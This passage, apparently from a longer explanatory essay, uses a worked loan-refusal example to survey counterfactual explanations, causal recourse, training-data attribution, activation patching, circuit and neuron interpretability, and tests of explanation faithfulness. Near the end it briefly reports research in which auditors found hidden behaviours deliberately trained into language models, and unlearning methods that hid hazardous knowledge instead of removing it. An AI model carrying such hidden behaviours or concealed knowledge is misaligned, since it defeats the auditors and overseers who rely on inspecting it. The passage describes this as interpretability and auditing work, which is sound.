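Sometimes the nearest change includes a different race. The law school data recorded race as 0 for white students and 1 for black students. Wachter and colleagues list five students, two of them black. For both black students, the nearest change that gave an average prediction was to raise their test score and change their race to white. This is evidence that the network treated them differently because of their recorded race.

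A counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't show that race was irrelevant. For the three white students, the search changed only the test score, although the same network made all five predictions.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object to some conclusions people draw from such tests. They consider the claim "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Assessing it means imagining Nora with a different race but otherwise the same. That seems to treat race as a physical trait that can be swapped for another, a view they consider scientifically outdated. Some philosophers deny that races exist, in which case there is nothing to swap. Others think history and social power create racial categories, which makes it hard to say what would stay the same about Nora if her race were different.

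In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed that a prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. They argued that researchers can at least vary how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what it means to perceive race. They want designers to state what they think race is, what they hold fixed when they change it, and why.

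This is a serious objection to claims about how Nora's life would have gone, but not to claims about a program. Replacing a 1 with a 0 in a data field and rerunning the program requires no theory of race. The test would still miss any effect that race had through other data, such as Nora's address.

### Changing the form and changing one's life

If Ana takes the figure of €2,250 as advice, whether it works depends on how she gets the extra income.

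| What Ana does | Monthly income | Stable job | Recent defaults | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a raise | €2,250 | Yes | 1 | 40 | Loan |
| Changes employer | €2,250 | No | 1 | 30 | Refusal |
| Changes employer for higher pay | €2,750 | No | 1 | 40 | Loan |
| Waits until the default is no longer recent | €1,800 | Yes | 0 | 56 | Loan |

Changing employer for €2,250 would even leave her one point worse off, because the new job does not yet count as stable. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example and add that timing matters, since it makes no sense to work exhausting hours for six months to get a raise if another six months in the same job would have been enough.

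Wachter and colleagues defend ignoring such side effects. They point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and that correcting a mistake changes nothing else about the person. They also think it would be extremely difficult for organisations to build accurate models of cause and effect and explain them to the public. Their argument works when someone wants to contest a decision, but not when they want advice about what to do next.

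### Working out what an action would do

A structural causal model uses equations to describe how a person's circumstances affect each other. Each circumstance is a variable, with an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and a background term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Setting a variable to a new value replaces its equation with that value. The other equations stay the same, so the change carries through to whatever the variable affects.

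Take Karimi and colleagues' applicant again, who earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and needs a total of $225,000 from the salary plus five times the balance. The equation for the balance is

balance = 0.3 × salary + other savings.

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question about one person has three steps:

1. Use the facts to work out the background term. This applicant's other savings are 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
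2. Change the variable in question. Here, set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the lender's total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, just enough for a loan.

Karimi and colleagues look for the action that takes the least effort and leads to approval once its consequences are included, rather than for the nearest altered case. Here, the nearest altered case has the same salary and another $5,000 in the bank. They measure effort by dividing each change by the range of the input. By that measure, saving the $5,000 directly takes about twice as much effort as getting the raise.

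They also tested the method on German credit data. The model classified one 32-year-old man, who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, as a risky customer. In the nearest approved case, he was six years older. The new method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, advice from the nearest approved case required on average 39% more effort than the new method's advice under one type of model and 65% more under another.

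These results depend on equations that the researchers fitted themselves. If the equations are right, the researchers' method can never require more effort than the alternative, because it searches directly for the action that takes the least effort. The experiment therefore shows how much effort people might save if the equations are right, not that real borrowers would save it.

The analyst also has to decide what kind of change an action makes. An applicant who borrows money from relatives adds to the bank balance but can keep saving as before, so the analyst should keep the savings equation in the model. One action can also directly change several inputs, as when Ana's move to a new employer changes both her income and her job stability. Karimi and colleagues mention this problem but leave it for later work.

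### What one has to know about causes

Nobody is likely to know all these equations for a real applicant. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, without the true equations, a lender cannot in general guarantee the result of an action that affects other inputs, however much data it has.

Suppose half the people who take an evening course end up with a high income, and so do half of those who do not. The course may have no effect on anyone, or it may raise the income of everyone who would otherwise have earned little and lower the income of everyone who would have earned a lot. A randomised trial would give the same result either way. But the difference matters to a low earner who skipped the course, because taking it would have made them a high earner only in the second case.

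The same paper offers two methods that need less knowledge. The first assumes a general form for the equations, calculates a range of likely results, and recommends an action that is likely to succeed with some margin. The second needs only a diagram of which variables affect which, and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. In experiments with artificial and partly artificial loan data, methods that relied on a single best guess at the equations often recommended actions that failed or required larger changes than necessary.

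Ana's bank might therefore be able to tell her that most people like her get a loan after taking a certain step. That could be useful, but it is a claim about a group and does not guarantee that the step would work for her.

### Advice that stops working

Ana may need months or years to follow the bank's advice, and her circumstances can change in the meantime. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated this with a fixed model and a population whose data followed a trend. Fifty time steps into the simulation, the advice failed more often when the trend was stronger, even when the advice came from methods designed to tolerate uncertainty about the applicant.

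For example, Ana might take a training course that adds €450 to whatever she would otherwise earn. If pay in her field falls by €100 while she is studying, she earns €2,150 and scores 38, so the bank refuses her again under the same rule. De Toni and colleagues propose a method that accounts for such trends, but it needs a good forecast of how people's circumstances will change.

Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Suppose Ana's bank can afford only 66 loans, and its 66 successful applicants all scored above 40. Twenty rejected applicants then raise their scores to exactly 40, as the bank advised, and everyone applies again. Now 86 people meet the old threshold of 40. If the bank lends to the 66 with the highest scores, it refuses all 20 people who followed its advice, even though its scoring formula has not changed.

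In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) tested a method that decides which applicants should receive advice and what score they should aim for, taking into account how much the threshold will rise. On four real and two artificial datasets, its advice was considerably more reliable than telling people to reach the old threshold. Giving each person a separate target could produce a higher success rate than giving everyone the same one, but it required more effort. For low to medium success rates, a common target often gave a better balance of success and effort.

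Jabbari assumes that everyone who receives advice follows it. The method does not increase the number of loans, so each person who succeeds takes a place from somebody else. It can also leave some refused applicants without advice, which might make sense for the group but would be hard to defend to someone who asked for help. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses the related problem of people who apply repeatedly. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, to choose advice while accounting for how that advice changes the pool of applicants.

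According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have suggested that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the bank told Ana that €2,250 would be enough, it would have to lend to her when she reached that income, even if it had changed its model. This would protect her from changes she could not foresee. But a bank with money for 66 loans could not keep its promise to all 20 people without turning away other customers or finding more money.

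### Improvement and gaming

People who follow advice on how to get a loan may become better borrowers, which researchers call improvement, or may only get better scores, which they call gaming. The difference matters when the lender retrains its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* gives the example of a company that selects job applicants for software engineering interviews. Its model favours people with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. An applicant can learn useful skills by studying for a degree, but can also use a tool that generates GitHub activity automatically. If many people use such tools, the activity will no longer indicate skill and the retrained model may ignore it, in which case applicants who followed the advice to be more active will have gained nothing.

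If Ana gets a real raise, she has more money to repay a loan. But suppose a friend's company officially pays her €450 a month and she secretly gives the money back. Her application then shows an income of €2,250, but she is no more able to repay the loan. If many applicants did this, reported income would predict repayment less well, and the bank's next model might give fewer points for income.

Staying in a job for two years is harder to classify. If steady wages help people repay, Ana becomes a better borrower by staying. But perhaps reliable people simply tend to keep their jobs, in which case staying just to earn the points would not make her more reliable. The loan rule is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell which is true by studying the algorithm.

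*Performative Validity* compares three ways to choose advice. Standard counterfactual explanations find the smallest change to a person's data that would lead the model to approve them. Causal recourse finds the action that takes the least effort and would lead to approval, taking its side effects into account. Improvement-focused recourse finds the action that takes the least effort and is likely to make the person qualified. The researchers simulated applicants who followed each kind of advice, refitted the model using data from before and after they acted, and counted how many of them the new model accepted.

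The experiments covered five artificial settings and one based on real data about college grades. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for people who had followed either method that aims only at approval fell by nearly 80% after the model was refitted. In all six settings, the acceptance rate stayed the same for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The paper states that a third of the refitting data came from after the advice, but its formula implies two thirds.

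The researchers made gaming easier than improvement to highlight the difference between the methods. The 80% therefore shows how badly advice can fail when gaming is easy, not how often it fails in practice. The settings were also very simple, with one input that affects whether people are qualified and one that only reflects it.

Even real improvement can fail to get a person accepted, as another of the paper's examples shows. Half the applicants for a job have a degree, and 55% of them are qualified, compared with 45% of those without one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are. The company accepts an applicant if at least half of the people with the same record are qualified. It therefore rejects only people with no degree and no GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified.

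Now suppose these people all get degrees. This makes about 18% of them qualified, so the group really has improved. But suppose the company then retrains its model on 800 old records and 200 new ones. The data will contain 400 people who already had a degree, of whom 220 are qualified, and 200 people with a new degree, of whom about 36 are qualified. Only 43% of these 600 people are qualified, so the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people the old model would have accepted.

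The paper proves that this cannot happen under certain conditions, for example if the unrecorded influences on people's qualifications change completely between applications. It recommends that organisations advise only actions that could make people better qualified. This is sensible for long-term advice, but a lender should not use it as a reason to withhold other true explanations. Deleting a stranger's default would not make Ana better qualified, but she needs to know that she would have got the loan without it.

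## What would happen if the algorithm itself were changed?

The bank could also have approved Ana's application as it stood by changing its algorithm. The simplest change is to a setting, such as lowering the threshold to 30. Every minimum income would then fall by €500, so someone with a stable job and one default would need €1,750, which is less than the €1,800 Ana earns.

The bank could instead cut the deduction for a default from 15 points to 6, which would give Ana exactly 40. This is a different policy, because lowering the threshold would help everyone who just missed it, while a smaller deduction would help only people with defaults.

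Part of an algorithm can make no difference in one case but change the outcome in others. For example, removing the extra 10 points for a stable job with no default would leave Ana's score at 31, but an applicant with a stable job, no default and €1,200 a month would drop from 44 points to 34 and lose the loan.

Removing the extra points would also change the explanation of Ana's refusal, because clearing her default would then raise her score by 15 points instead of 25.

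The bank can rerun all its stored applications under the new setting and list the decisions that change. The list would be exact for past applicants, but it would not show who else would have applied under a more generous rule.

### Retraining without a record

If the bank's program learned the rule from past loans, someone might ask whether Ana would have got a loan if it had learned from different ones. The direct way to find out is to delete a record, retrain the program and run Ana's application through the new version.

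Suppose the program learns only the deduction for a default, by averaging one figure from each of ten past loans. Nine of the figures are 14 and one is 24, so the average is 15. Without that one unusual loan to a stranger, the average would be 14 and Ana would score 32, which is one point higher but still far below 40.

Retraining a large model once for every record would take far too long. Statisticians have a shortcut from the 1970s, the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. It estimates the effect of deleting a record from the slopes of the trained model:

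change in output ≈ (1/n) × s × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of records. The slope g is the rate at which the error on the deleted record changes as the learned number rises. The curvature H measures how sharply the error across all the records rises as the learned number moves away from its fitted value, and s is the effect of the learned number on the output.

In the example, the error on a record is half the squared difference between the learned number and the record's figure, so g is 15 − 24 = −9 and H is 1. Each extra point of deduction lowers Ana's score by one, so s is −1. The estimate is (1/10) × (−1) × 1 × (−9) = 0.9 points, and the true answer is 1. The two differ because the formula calculates the effect of reducing the record's weight very slightly, then scales that effect up in proportion to estimate the effect of removing the record. With thousands of records, the estimate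 is usually much closer to the true answer.

Koh and Liang tested the formula by retraining a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits, deleting each of the 500 most influential images in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, even though the network did not meet the formula's assumptions.

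Koh and Liang also showed how influence functions can help to find a fault, using a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its training data covered about 20,000 patients. Only 24 were children under ten, of whom three had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, of whom three had. The model trained on the remaining data made wrong predictions for many other children. Its weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 inputs had a larger weight than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang then took one child the model had got wrong and calculated the influence of every training record on that prediction. Each of the four children's records had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next record. Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves, so they knew what to look for.

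### Predicting the effect of different training data

A single training record rarely determines the outcome of a case, so it would be more useful to know what the bank's model would do if it had been trained without the loans made in a recession. But removing a whole group of records can change a model too much for an estimate based on tiny changes to be reliable, and Koh and Liang left that problem open.

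Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many models on random subsets of the data and recorded each model's output for one case. They then fitted a formula that predicts the output from the list of records used in training. The formula is a surrogate for the whole training process. Even a simple weighted sum predicted the outputs well, but the method requires training all those models first.

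Randomness in training also makes it hard to measure the effect of deleting a record. Neural networks usually start from random weights and process their training records in random order, so training twice on the same data can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. If two models trained on identical data give Ana 31 and 33, and one trained without a certain record gives her 32, deleting that record may have had no effect.

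Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note that earlier methods predict how newly trained models would behave on average, but Ana wants to know about the particular model that refused her. Their method, MAGIC, keeps the starting weights and the order of the records fixed, then calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training. To test it, they repeatedly removed a random 1% of the data, retrained the model and compared its error with the error MAGIC had predicted. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion weights, trained further on examples of instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

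MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested it only up to 20%. It also works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on training, which may require changes to the training procedure. Explaining one output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so a bank that wanted to explain 34 refusals would need the compute for more than 100 training runs.

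### Tracing facts in language models

For large language models, most researchers still use approximations that need less computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several by teaching a model invented facts, with a known set of documents containing each one. When a single document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

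Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the methods averaging their scores over a whole document, when only a few of its words state the fact. Using a different measure of error and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. But finding a document that states a fact is different from predicting what would happen without it, because deleting one of 50 documents that state the same fact may change nothing.

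In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences relevant to certain facts, and kept the facts that only the full model had learned. They then checked whether the methods ranked those sentences highly. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. With one method on Wikipedia text, 66% mentioned only one half. Such sentences may still help a model learn the fact, so ranking them highly is not always a mistake, but they would be a strange answer to "where did the model get this?" The methods did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten sentences showed the right construction. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure the effect of chance.

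*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three further studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing a language model's training data. Readers should therefore treat a list of "influential documents" as leads to follow up.

Retraining is easier for Ana's bank. The ECB found that banks mostly score credit with decision trees, which usually train quickly on ordinary tables of data, so the bank can delete the recession loans, retrain and look at the result. The influence formula would be a poor choice anyway, because it requires a slope and a tree's output changes in jumps.

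### Changing the parts of a neural network

A neural network computes its output using many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which later layers use. Researchers can overwrite activations while the network runs and see how this affects the output.

Imagine a network that has learned the loan rule. One part holds the points for income, another holds the combined points for the job and the defaults, and a final part adds them up. The researcher does not yet know this. Ablation means switching a part off, usually by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many cases. Activation patching replaces it with the value from another case:

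1. Run the network on Ben's application and save the activations.
2. Start running it on Ana's application.
3. At the chosen part, replace Ana's activation with Ben's.
4. Let the rest of the network finish, and compare the output with Ana's original one.

| Run | Income part | Job-and-default part | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36 | −5 | 31 | Refusal |
| Ben | 36 | 20 | 56 | Loan |
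| Ana, with Ben's income part | 36 | −5 | 31 | Refusal |
| Ana, with Ben's job-and-default part | 36 | 20 | 56 | Loan |
| Ana, job-and-default part set to zero | 36 | 0 | 36 | Refusal |
| Ana, job-and-default part set to its average | 36 | 8 | 44 | Loan |

Patching shows that the job-and-default part accounts for the whole difference between Ana and Ben. The two ablations lead to different conclusions about whether that part is responsible for the refusal. The replacement value is a choice, like the baseline of an attribution, and anyone who reports an ablation has to state it.

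### Does a simpler algorithm describe the network?

In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a way to test an account of how a network works. Patching one part at a time does not by itself provide such an account. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm, says which part of the network corresponds to each of its steps, and makes the same swaps in the algorithm and the network. If the account is right, their outputs should match after every swap.

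Two algorithms can agree on every application and still differ in this test. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first adds the points for income and job, then deals with defaults. Their proposed algorithm gives every applicant the right score. Carl has €1,000 a month, no stable job and two defaults. If the algorithm's first step uses Carl's data and the rest uses Ana's, the first step gives 20 points and Ana's default brings the total to 5. No swap in the network gives Ana 5. Using Carl's income part gives her 15, using his job-and-default part gives 6, and using both gives −10. The proposed algorithm therefore reaches the same scores as the network by different steps, which submitting applications could not have revealed.

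### A circuit for choosing a name

Kevin Wang and colleagues carried out one of the best-known studies of this kind in 2022, on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". To find out how it does this, they looked at its 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word's position to another's.

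They identified 26 heads that together find the name that appears twice, suppress it, and copy the remaining name. A group of parts that performs a task together is called a circuit. To test this circuit, they ablated all the other heads, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences. The full model scored the correct name an average of 3.56 points above the wrong one, on a logarithmic scale where that gap means odds of about 35 to 1. With only the circuit intact, the average gap was 87% as large.

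Wang and colleagues also ablated the three heads that do most of the copying. The lead fell by only 5%, because other heads, which the researchers called backups, did the copying instead. Someone who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that the three main heads hardly mattered. Carl's refusal presents the same problem, since clearing his defaults would not reverse it while his income is still too low.

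### States that never occur and descriptions that all fit

Altering a network can also put it in a state that no real case produces. In the table above, the job-and-default part has an average of 8, but under the loan rule no applicant can get 8 points for job and defaults. The final part of this network only adds, so the 8 causes no problem. In a real network, later layers may respond to an unfamiliar value in ways unrelated to how they normally work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that patching can even change an output by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, which makes the patched part look as if it normally controls the output.

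A harder problem is that different descriptions can pass the same tests. A network that computes whether exactly one of two statements is true could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether either one is true while the other is false. These procedures have different intermediate steps. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks trained on logical tasks like this and found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that several algorithms could match the same network under causal abstraction.

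This problem is worse because researchers can choose which internal values correspond to which steps. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the translation between values and steps can be as complicated as the researcher likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They obtained a perfect match between an algorithm for the Mary and John task and language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the match came from the complicated translation.

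*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating how uncertain it is and testing it against specific alternatives. A sensible minimum would be to run the same method on an untrained network. If it finds an equally convincing explanation there, the explanation of the trained network has little support.

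Tests can still rule out some internal explanations. The incorrect account of the loan network failed when somebody swapped in Carl's data. But passing the tests only shows that a description is one of those that fit. How many others fit depends on which swaps the researcher tried and how simple the translation had to be.

### Circuit tracing

The GPT-2 study took a lot of manual work on one kind of sentence. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a more automated method called circuit tracing. Researchers first train a replacement for some of the network's layers, built from "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, a program then graphs which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

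When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to "Austin". To check this in the original model, they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had an intermediate step for the state.

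The graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. In a smaller research model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original only about half the time, so the graphs for individual prompts include unexplained correction terms. The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to some words and not others. The researchers reported getting satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

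### Can researchers read the neurons directly?

Researchers built these replacements because single neurons seemed too confusing to study. In 2023, Anthropic gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons were readable, researchers could describe the network itself instead of an imitation of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave some support to this idea by tracing circuits directly through neurons and showing that they are as sparse a basis as one popular kind of learned feature.

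In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the numbers depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as a single job that grew, but another researcher might count two.

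In November, Anthropic published related evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata's general view but is a different claim, because a neuron can serve two unrelated facts while adding only one thing each time. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the fourth Gospel's author.

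Even if every neuron were readable, there might be too many to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised sections of a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or piece of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could give an applicant an explanation with 286,000 parts. A circuit for one answer may be far smaller, but somebody has to find and test it.

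### What this offers for a deployed system

For most lenders, the simplest interventions are also the most useful. A bank that uses decision trees, which have no neurons to patch, can instead change a threshold and rerun its applications, or drop a set of records and retrain. These experiments give exact answers about its own system if it has kept the old model, the training data and a record of any random choices made in training. Without them, it can build a similar model, but it cannot determine what the model that refused Ana would have done.

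Research on the insides of networks is more useful to engineers and auditors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into language models. It also found that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A lender whose network reads free-text applications might similarly look for a part of the network that responds to foreign names. If ablating that part changed some decisions, the lender would have good reason to investigate. If no decisions changed, names might still have an effect, because other parts could have taken over. The lender would also need to change the names in the applications and run them again.

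## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the algorithm?

Testing an explanation means working out what the algorithm would do if the explanation were true, and then checking whether it does that. What to check depends on the kind of claim.

Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to test. If the bank tells Ana that €2,250 a month would have been enough, a tester can enter that income, leave her other inputs alone and run the same version of the program. The program gives her 40 points and a loan, so the claim is true. If the bank adds that no lower income would have been enough, the tester has to try lower incomes too. For the loan rule, one run at €2,249 is enough, because earning less never raises the score. But a learned model might approve Ana at €2,000, refuse her at €2,100 and approve her again at €2,250, so the tester would have to check the whole range of lower incomes.

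A single exception refutes a sufficient reason. Ana's income and her one default supposedly guarantee a refusal, which leaves only her job to vary, so two runs are enough to check this. When many inputs are left to vary, there may be too many combinations to try. If a tester tries 1,000 of them at random and finds no exception, exceptions probably make up less than about 0.3% of the total. To guarantee that there are none, a solver has to prove it.

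One can test a surrogate by measuring how often it agrees with the original model on new cases, but a high overall rate can hide poor agreement near the threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new applicants score within five points of the threshold. If the surrogate agrees with the bank on about half of these and about 95% of the other 900, it agrees on about 905 cases overall, but it does no better than chance on the applicants whom a small change could help.

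### What does an attribution predict?

Attributions are harder to test because it is often unclear what predictions follow from the numbers. If the baseline is the applicant with €2,000 a month, no stable job and no default, Ana's Shapley values are −4 for income, +15 for the job and −20 for the default. Another attribution is −4, +10 and −25, the effect of each input when the other two keep their actual values. A tester can reset Ana's inputs to the baseline and compare the change in her score with the change each attribution implies.

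| Inputs reset to the baseline | Actual change in score | Shapley values predict | Single-change numbers predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Stable job | −10 | −15 | −10 |
| Default | +25 | +20 | +25 |
| All three | +9 | +9 | +19 |

Infidelity, a common measure of error, is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual changes. Over the first three rows, it is about 16.7 for the Shapley values and 0 for the single-change numbers. Over all four rows, it is 12.5 for the Shapley values and 25 for the single-change numbers, so the choice of rows determines which has the lower error.

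In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse eight published tests. Some check whether an attribution's numbers match changes in the output. Others check whether altering the most important inputs changes the output, or whether keeping only those inputs preserves it. Shanklin et al. prove that, for three of the tests, any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone says what the explanation claims, and that the explanation's purpose should help to determine what it claims.

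The main example is a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give refused applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either problem in the notice. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

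Ranking inputs by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this example but fail in other cases. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing. Carl's refusal has the same structure. A bank that wants to help people find errors may have to test pairs of changes as well as single ones.

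### Removing the inputs that supposedly matter

A popular test of attributions is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and measure how much the model's output or accuracy changes. In a picture, this usually means painting over the pixels that supposedly matter. But a model may fail on the altered picture just because it wasn't trained on any like it.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network labelled 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these labelled 63.53% correctly. So the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, and more than four fifths of the first network's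 drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on altered photographs.

They therefore proposed retraining the network after every removal. For each attribution method, they painted over the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test picture, trained five new networks and measured their accuracy. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should make accuracy fall steeply. On three photo datasets, integrated gradients and two other basic methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

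Another test used an artificial problem in which only four of 16 inputs were informative. Those four were deliberately ranked last, the worst possible order. Without retraining, removing the useless inputs quickly reduced accuracy, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until only the four informative inputs were left.

Retraining produces a different model from the one that made the decision, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If Ana's bank deleted defaults from its records and retrained, the new model might rely on late rent payments and refuse nearly the same people. Defaults would then seem hardly to matter, although the original model took 25 points from Ana for hers. Retraining is better for finding out whether other inputs carry the same information than for explaining a past decision.

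If the model is not retrained after inputs are removed, the test result depends on what replaces them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects which attribution method scores best.

Designers can reduce the problem by training a model on incomplete inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated margin, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. A bank that buys a finished model cannot easily meet this standard. However, loan applications need less drastic changes than photographs, since someone with Ana's income and no default is an ordinary applicant.

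Researchers can also apply such tests to a network's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model, one by one, and compared the effects with SHAP's numbers. The correlation with the size of the effects was only 0.26 in one set of tests, and there was no reliable correlation with their direction. The weights of a simple linear model correlated better with direction, at 0.41.

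### Does the explanation change when the model does?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two simpler checks and applies them to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network.

One check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redraws the map at each stage. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that depends on what it learned should look very different. The other check shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a network until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network can only guess about new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

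The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using any model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative numbers was gone. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have taken it for a good explanation.

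*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed them on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. The original failures therefore show only that the method can produce explanations that don't depend on the model.

Passing these checks is also weak evidence and cannot show that an explanation is right. A program that computed meaningless numbers from the model's weights would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. The checks can still expose an explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

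### Models with a known rule

If researchers write the model themselves, they can compare an explanation with a rule they already know. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand so that each one behaves in a single, known way. One adds up weighted inputs, for example, and in another some inputs cancel the effect of others. They then ran seven common attribution methods on them. This table gives the average squared error for four of the methods, where 0 is perfect:

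| Method | Weighted sum | Interacting inputs | Cancelling inputs | Logical "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |

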